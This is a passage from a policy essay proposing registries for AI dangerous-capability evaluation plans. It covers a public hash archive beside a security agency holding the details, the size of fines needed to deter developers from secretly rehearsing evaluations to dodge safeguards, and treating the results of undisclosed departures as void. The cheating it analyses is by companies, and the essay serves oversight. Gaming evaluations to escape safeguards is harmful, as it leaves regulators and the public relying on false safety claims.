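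ClinicalTrials.gov is an encouraging precedent for a government registry. However, the US government's handling of its AI testing framework suggests that it might not publish the entries. A records request could then force the release of some of the material at an unpredictable time, which is awkward for a plan meant to stay sealed until a set date.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a new body to accredit evaluators, help fund them and protect their independence. The paper argues that safety claims currently rely entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they have chosen. Although the paper doesn't propose a registry, a clearinghouse could run one and refuse to accredit evaluators who worked without registered plans.

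Splitting the job between two bodies would avoid some of these problems. An independent archive could keep a single public list with the date, model, capability, threshold and number of attempts for each evaluation, plus a hash of the full plan. A government security agency or an approved contractor could hold the dangerous details. The archive would then have nothing dangerous to leak, and the agency or contractor couldn't hide that a plan existed.

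### What a breach would cost

Gabriel Alfour, a co-founder of Torchbearer Community, objects that even a perfectly trustworthy warning matters only if somebody has to act on it. In the group's summary of his argument, no meaningful regulation would yet halt or constrain a model because of its evaluation results. The accord doesn't change this. Mascellino reported that President Trump called it morally binding and thought AI companies should police themselves. Companies sometimes act on bad results, as OpenAI did with Astra, but they can choose not to.

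A fine may not be enough to deter cheating. Suppose strict safeguards would cost Tessel's developer $100 million in delays and extra work, and a private rehearsal would let it avoid those safeguards. If it has a one in five chance of being caught, a $10 million fine costs it $2 million on average. The fine would have to exceed $500 million to make cheating unprofitable. If logs and inspectors raised the chance of being caught to four in five, the fine would only have to exceed $125 million. Better inspection could therefore deter cheating as well as a very large fine, and regulators may find it easier to get. Drug registration also showed that regulators may not impose the fines available to them.

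A simpler penalty is to disregard the result. If Tessel's developer departs from its plan without saying so, the test counts as unresolved and the strict safeguards apply until Tessel passes a new test. When the breach is publicly visible, this removes the whole $100 million gain without a court case. Like the journal editors' rule, the penalty is easy to apply and predict. It is too weak on its own to deter hidden runs, because a developer that escapes detection four times out of five still makes a large gain on average.

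Someone other than the developer's managers would have to apply this penalty. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators take serious or unresolved concerns to the company's board, and to a government body if other mechanisms fail. The board committees and auditors that the accord calls for could handle concerns at board level. Large customers, such as banks or government departments, could act somewhat as journals do by refusing to buy any model without a registered evaluation, which would give developers a commercial reason to register.

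The penalty should apply only to undisclosed departures. If every departure brought one, developers would protect themselves by registering plans too vague to break.
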